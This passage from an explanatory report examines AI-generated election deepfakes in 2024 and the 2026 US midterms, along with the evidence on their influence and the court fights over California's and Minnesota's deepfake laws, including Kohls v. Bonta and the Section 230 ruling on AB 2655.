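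The legal outcome was mixed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, proposed fining Kramer $6 million that May and adopted the fine in September. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the first fine the agency had proposed over generative AI. But the FCC (2024) described the violation as spoofing, or falsifying the number that appears on the recipient's phone, and the same rule would have covered a call recorded by a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024). Kramer also faced more than two dozen criminal charges in New Hampshire for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

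### Fakes from Russia

Foreign operators made fakes too, and some of the best known relied on human performers. In the fall of 2024, a Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516 released fraudulent videos containing unfounded accusations against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and another that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Donald Trump. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the network stages scenes with actors and then passes the videos to influencers with large followings. Darren Linvill, who tracks the network at Clemson University, said that it typically uses AI to replace an actor's face with another.

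The Bucks County video drew a fast response. The county's Republican Party publicly said it was false, and a day later three federal agencies attributed it to Russia. The party's denial was especially credible because the video was supposed to show a crime against its own candidate.

A classified US intelligence review of the whole 2024 election, completed in 2025, found no evidence that any foreign country had successfully interfered, according to Matishak (2026) in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. Matishak relied on unnamed sources, and the review was still secret in September 2026. The finding covers only "interference", which officials define as attacks on the voting process, such as hacking election systems. They call attempts to sway voters "influence", and the same review found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns.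 Russia's was the most significant and favored Trump.

### Counting the fakes

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the broadest check on the predictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world and judged whether each was meant to deceive. For those that were, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

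Half of the cases, 39 of 78, involved no intent to deceive. Some of these were parodies or chatbot errors. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other half included four financial scams, so the non-deceptive share is 39 of 74 if only political content counts. Each of the deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One of them was a video of a hired actor that the database had wrongly listed as AI.

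Kapoor and Narayanan thought a voice impersonator could have recorded the New Hampshire call about as easily as a machine. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the US election, found "cheap fakes", made with simpler methods such as slowing down or selectively cutting video, seven times as often as AI content. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a recording of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

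The database is probably incomplete, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged, although another list that began earlier had only 133 entries. Their cost comparison is more convincing for a single fake than for a large campaign. A few hundred dollars is little for someone planning one robocall, but the total rises quickly for an operator who wants thousands of different messages in several languages, which is the use DiResta worries about. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Nimmo, see distribution as the obstacle. They replied that the extra material competes for the attention of the same partisans, who already believe it.

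Simon and Altay also asked whether a fake that did reach people would change their votes. Most voters come to an election with long-standing loyalties, and decades of research suggest that campaigns rarely shift them. One analysis combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. An eight-month online ad campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates.

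These results make mass persuasion by AI look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about a deepfake released late in a campaign. Removing ads takes away both sides' messages, whose effects may have been canceling out. Ordinary ads also contain roughly what people expect to hear, whereas a fake scandal is meant to shock them. The historical research Wilde cited on covertly spread scandal is closer to the case people feared.

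### What a quiet election can show

The absence of visible disruption is weak evidence that deepfakes had no effect, since nobody can rerun an election without them and compare the results. A deepfake that persuaded one voter in 300 to stay home could decide a very close race, and no ordinary poll would be precise enough to detect it. Some fakes may have gone unnoticed because they circulated in private chats or passed as real. Others may have done harm through the liar's dividend, which Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately left out of their study.

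The short lists of known deepfakes are much better evidence against the predictions of catastrophe, because people would have noticed one. Journalists and fact-checkers looked for deepfakes all year, and losing candidates had a strong motive to point to them. If deepfakes had overwhelmed elections in many countries, the lists would be longer and at least a few results would be in serious dispute as a result. Simon and Altay concluded that other factors mattered far more in 2024, including politicians' willingness to lie.

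But 2024 may also have been quiet because campaigns held back. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. That caution could fade faster than voters' loyalties change, since a campaign can drop it as soon as a rival uses generative AI without a backlash.

### Campaign ads in the 2026 midterms

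The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. By October 11, 2026, it had found more than $137 million in spending on 220 videos, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

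These totals cover ads made at least partly with AI, and the AI part may be as harmless as a generated handshake in place of stock footage. Most of the money also went toward showing the ads rather than making them. However, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group's count is too low. Its staff find AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and no federal rule requires a label. More than 70% of the videos the group had found by October carried no disclosure.

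Some of the ads were clearly deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran one in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech about God and gender that Talarico never gave. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims in such ads may influence even viewers who recognize the use of AI. He also worried that voters would give up on trying to know what to believe.

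Ads like this differ from foreign propaganda in two ways. Paxton's campaign posted the video under its own name, so viewers could take its motives into account, which they cannot do with a fake persona. An American candidate with money can also buy airtime, so distribution, the obstacle that stops most foreign operators, is hardly a problem. The small number of deepfakes in 2024 therefore turned out to be a poor guide to 2026, but the research on how little ads persuade people still applies.

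### Foreign deception in the midterms

Storm-1516 also returned. On October 20, 2026, a month-old X account with few followers posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, which had roughly 857,000 views within a day of its release. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones. Some views may have come from automated accounts, but the video still received far more attention than most operations in OpenAI's reports.

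MPR News's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes similar videos about Talarico and Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. The Brown video used the name and picture of a former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were invented. Hany Farid, who had written about the liar's dividend with Chesney and Citron, considered the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" but thought AI had probably generated the Talarico one. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes other videos in which fake celebrities told people not to vote for Democrats.

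Linvill does not think the Russians expect to convert anyone. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea counted the views, thought the last posts before the vote were meant to make people angry or afraid and so affect turnout. That is a more realistic goal than changing minds, since the experiment with 2 million voters did find a small effect on turnout.

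Administration officials told Congress that cheap AI tools had brought a wider range of actors into influence operations, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, Matishak reports. Josh Goldstein and colleagues had predicted this in 2023. In 2024 federal agencies sometimes issued more than one warning a week about foreign threats to the election, but in 2026 officials said they would release none. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, also found that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened. Exposing the fakes fell largely to academics, private firms and reporters.

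After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported experts' view that the real harm may have been deeper division and less trust. That is plausible but much harder to check than a prediction about who wins. Because fewer people in government are looking for foreign campaigns or speaking about them, a quiet election in 2026 is weaker evidence than a quiet one in 2024.

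### Voters who ask a chatbot

The experiments that Simon and Altay described tested campaign contact and advertising, not a machine that can answer each of a voter's objections for as long as the voter keeps talking, so their average effect of zero should not be extended to chatbots. For now, chatbots' influence on elections is limited mostly by how people use them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined records of real conversations and found that between 5 and 18% of queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

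Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible, and found most answers accurate, at rates of about 92 to 95%. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. At those rates, a voter who relies on a chatbot could miss an election because of a mistake, even if no one tried to deceive them.

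## State election deepfake laws and the court challenges

No federal rule requires labels on AI-made political ads, so regulation has been left to the states. Texas passed the first law in 2019, and most of the other early laws followed in 2023 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes*. About 20 states had a law by the 2024 election. By September 12, 2025, the number had reached 28, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

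Lawfare co-sponsored the American Association of Political Consultants' panel on these laws, *Assessing AI Labels on Political Ads in the 2024 Election*. Quinta Jurecic, a senior editor at Lawfare, moderated it. The speakers were Julie Sweet of the consultants' association, Berin Szóka of the think tank TechFreedom, and Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University, the earlier Lawfare podcast guest. They discussed how the new labels affected the candidates who used them and whether the laws would survive First Amendment challenges.

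Brennen and his colleagues tested the first question in an experiment published in October 2024. Viewers who saw an AI label tended to think less of the candidate who had made the ad. An honest campaign that labels its ads therefore tends to hurt its own candidate, while a dishonest one can leave the label off. Most of the AI videos found in the 2026 midterms had no label. A lower opinion of the candidate also doesn't show that viewers were better informed, since a label can disclose that AI was used without identifying what is false.

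### What the laws contain

State laws either require AI-made political content to carry a disclosure or ban distributing some of it. The two types overlap because most of the 28 states exempt content with a disclosure. Chesney and Citron had argued in their law review article that a flat ban on deepfakes would be undesirable because digitally altering media is not inherently harmful.

Each law has to define deceptive content, usually as media that a reasonable person would mistake for a real recording. It also has to specify what the distributor must have known or intended, and who may sue. More than half of the 28 states apply their laws only in a set period before an election. Many also exempt satire, sometimes only if the satirist labels it.

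Tech Policy Press' *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* reports that state legislators worried most about false information reaching the public, but also about fakes that could damage their own reputations and chances of reelection. They knew they were regulating political speech, which the Constitution strongly protects, and Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills for that reason. The laws that passed had little visible effect in 2024, and Tech Policy Press' comparison of the first eighteen found no apparent prosecutions.

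### One parody under AB 2839

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," brought the leading court case. On July 26, 2024, he released a fake campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He put the word "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video on X, where it drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. On September 17, Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

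One of the bills, AB 2839, restricted the people who distribute deepfakes. Its tests apply to the Harris video in this way:

1. The video must be an advertisement or another public communication about an election. This one was about a candidate, so it qualifies.
2. Someone must have digitally created or altered it so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. This is the hard step. The words were absurd, but the voice was realistic, and Musk's post did not mention that the video was a parody.
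3. It must show a candidate saying something she did not say, and be reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her electoral prospects. Harris never said those words, and political ridicule is usually meant to do harm.
4. The distributor must act knowingly and with malice, which here means knowing that the content is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. This test comes from defamation law. It protects a person who shares a fake by mistake, but not a parodist, who always knows.
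5. The distribution must take place within 120 days before a California election. For the November 2024 vote, that period began on July 8. Kohls first posted the video before the law existed, but sharing it again after September 17 would have counted.
6. Satire is exempt only if it carries a label for the whole length of the video, in text at least as large as the largest text on screen. In Kohls's video, the label would have filled the frame.

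If the video failed these tests, the candidate or anyone who had seen it could sue for damages and a court order to stop further distribution.

On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839, a California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) described the law as "a hammer instead of a scalpel." He left in place only the requirement that audio recordings include a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that a separate state law still required candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in ads.

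### Strict scrutiny

Mendez made his ruling permanent on August 29, 2025. By then The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California blogger, had joined the challenge. Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to pass strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The test requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

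In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Judge Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them, which is the first half of the strict scrutiny test. He cited the New Hampshire robocall and the state's expert, who said that deepfakes can confuse people and discourage them from voting. This was fairly generous to California, because the research that Simon and Altay reviewed gives more reason to doubt large effects.

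The state lost on the second half. Mendez said it could have used narrower laws, and gave examples:

- It could have covered only lies that actually interfere with voters or intimidate them, or false statements about when, where and how to vote.
- It could have let only the candidates whom a fake actually harmed bring a case, as defamation law does.
- It could have paid for public education or relied on fact-checkers.

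He also objected that AB 2839 punished harmful fakes of a candidate but not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. The requirement to label satire failed too, because a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke."

Mendez struck down the audio rule, which he had left in place in 2024, along with the rest of the law. He had also written in 2024 that a labeling requirement might be constitutional if it were narrow enough, which leaves some room for disclosure laws. California wanted him to judge the satire label by the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures. He refused, partly because satire is creative work, and said the label would fail under either test because of its size. A small label on a candidate's paid ad would be easier to defend than one that covers a comedian's video.

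### California's defense

California's strongest argument addresses the fear that a state will make itself the judge of political truth. The Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argues that the law covers only media showing people doing or saying things they indisputably did not do or say. A court would have to decide only whether Harris had spoken the words in the recording, not whether she was a good vice president, which makes such a case easier to judge than most campaign lies.

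The state also said that ordinary satire was never at risk. It argued that no reasonable person thinks a Saturday Night Live sketch shows the real president, so the sketch is not "materially deceptive" and needs no label. But this was hard to reconcile with California's statement to the court in 2024 that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. If the state's own lawyers could not say clearly whether the most famous example was illegal, a satirist could hardly know in advance. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers, Mendez treated that uncertainty as evidence that the law was too vague.

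California had a good reason for wanting the label on the video itself. Kohls's title identified the video as a parody, but Musk shared the video without the title. A label inside the picture would have been visible to everyone who saw the repost.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, supported the state, arguing that the California laws were no different from other laws on false speech or on impersonating politicians, according to Mealey's *Amici Brief Court On Constitutionality Of California AI-Speech Laws* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted that EPIC conceded AB 2839 reached further than the impersonation laws did, though the comparison is appealing because a voice clone does impersonate someone.

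### AB 2655 and Section 230

The second bill, AB 2655, required large online platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, and to remove some of that content and label the rest. Platforms had 72 hours after a report to make any required removal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X Corp. and Rumble, a video platform, sued.

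The challengers won without any ruling on free speech. Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post, bars treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content. Publishers decide whether to keep, remove or label a post, so a state that penalizes a platform for leaving a post up is treating it as the publisher, and federal law overrides the state's. Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025. Two weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing any part of the law against X Corp. and Rumble.

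The order names only those two companies, but California also agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other online platforms. Because of that promise, Mendez did not rule on the free speech claims that Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee had brought against the law.

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered in March. X Corp. relied on Section 230, while Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) argued that the law also violates the First Amendment. Eleven outside briefs supported the challengers, according to X Corp.'s lawyers at Cahill (2026). In MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, the challengers say California never proved that the content it targets had deceived "a single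 voter."

A ruling based only on Section 230 would settle little about deepfakes. It would apply equally to a state law requiring platforms to remove any other kind of post, and Congress could change the result by amending the statute.

### Minnesota and the limits of a failed challenge

Minnesota passed its own ban, with criminal penalties, in 2023. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in *Kohls v. Ellison* ten days after Kohls sued California. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block the law while the case went on, but did not decide whether it was constitutional.

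The judge held that Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs for a court to hear a case, because his videos were labeled as parody. A reasonable person would not believe them, so the law did not threaten him. Franson's request for an early court order failed because such orders are for people who need urgent protection, and she had waited more than a year after the law passed to ask for one.

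Kohls got much further in California with the same kind of video. The state did not dispute his standing, and AB 2839 had a labeling rule specifically for satire. In Minnesota, the more obvious his joke was, the weaker his claim that the law endangered him. Someone whose deepfake could fool voters would have a better claim to standing but would be a much less attractive plaintiff.

In April 2025, X Corp. brought a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, which relies on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. As a platform, X Corp. avoids Kohls's difficulty because it carries everyone's videos, including convincing ones. The Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* says the group has filed briefs against the Minnesota law in Kohls's case and against AB 2655.

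The Free Speech Center's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* says that courts have so far found these laws constitutionally flawed. That fairly describes the California rulings, but the January 2025 Minnesota decision supports neither side on the constitutional question.

### Whether deepfakes are different

The main obstacle to bans is *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. There was no majority opinion, but most justices rejected the idea that speech loses protection just because it is false. States can still punish lies that cause certain recognized harms, as in fraud, defamation or impersonating an official. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) reviews the laws of 20 states and finds that *Alvarez* strongly protects false political speech.

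California argued that deepfakes fit within the exceptions because a fake meant to trick people into voting for someone is a kind of fraud, and a candidate who spreads one gains votes much as a swindler gains money. This argument is too broad. A candidate who lies about an opponent's record in a speech is also seeking votes, so if votes count as that kind of gain, the state could punish a great deal of ordinary campaigning.

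A better argument is that a deepfake counterfeits evidence. Readers can doubt a written claim that a candidate took a bribe, but a fake video of the bribe seems to let them see it for themselves. Rini's point about recordings as a check on testimony supports treating deepfakes differently from written claims. Protect Democracy (2024), which backed neither side in Kohls's case, argued that many political deepfakes are unprotected speech and that states can justify disclosure laws for them.

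Opponents of these laws argue that existing law already covers the worst cases. FIRE, a free speech group, notes that a person can sue for defamation over a deepfake that deceives people and damages that person's reputation. But a defamation case can take years, and it does little about a fake that shows a broken voting machine or tells people to stay home. The robocall case supports both views, since an old rule was enough for the federal fine but the state prosecution failed.

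Counter-speech, or answering false speech with true speech, requires time. The law review note *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* describes how opponents of an earlier California bill pointed to a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi that journalists had quickly debunked. The note concluded that states were neglecting counter-speech. California replied in 2025 that deepfakes are "sticky," because they still affect people who know they are fake, and that the government cannot correct videos that circulate in encrypted chats.

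Mendez gave more weight to the challengers' expert, who said that X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot, Grok, were already working at scale. This shows that corrections can reach many posts, but not that they arrive before people vote or that people believe them. Still, the state had the burden of proof and had not shown that it had tried milder methods first.

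The 1927 opinion that Mendez quoted in favor of counter-speech applies only "if there be time" to respond. There would be too little time in Chesney and Citron's scenario, where a fake is released on the eve of an election. But AB 2839 applied for four months before the vote, long enough to answer almost any fake. A ban limited to the last few days, and to fakes that depict voting or a candidate's supposed crime, would match the danger more closely. It would still need to exempt satire without imposing conditions that ruin the joke.

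### Operators abroad

California listed foreign deepfakes among the dangers that justified AB 2839, and suggested that the people behind them might have no First Amendment claim. It cited a 2020 Supreme Court decision holding that foreign organizations acting abroad have no such rights. But Americans have some right to receive foreign propaganda. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist political material from abroad.

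The practical problems of enforcing these laws matter more. A voter in Sacramento can't easily sue an anonymous operator in St. Petersburg, and a Russian court is unlikely to enforce a California judgment. The Americans who spread the operator's video are easier to find, but many of them believe it is real, and California's AB 2839 doesn't hold people liable for sharing a fake in good faith.

The law's definition would also exclude much of what foreign operators do. It covers only audio and visual media, so it does not apply to the written posts that make up most AI propaganda. It requires digital creation or alteration, so it would not cover the Bucks County video if the operators simply filmed an actor.

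Platforms are the only parties a state can reach no matter where the operator lives. AB 2655 would have regulated them, so Section 230 blocks the approach with the best chance of stopping foreign deepfakes. AB 2839 avoided Section 230 by targeting speakers, but the speakers it could reach were mostly Americans, whom the First Amendment protects.

Federal agencies have better tools because they can act on who is behind a message and whether they hid their role, regardless of what the message says. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence US elections, and it requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register. Prosecutors used the registration law to charge two RT employees in the Tenet Media case. The Treasury can sanction a contractor, and the Justice Department can seize web domains, as it did with the RT bot farm in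 July 2024. Charges seldom bring anyone in Russia to trial, but seizures and sanctions can take away an operation's websites and money. Investigators must first find the operation, which is harder without the FBI's task force.
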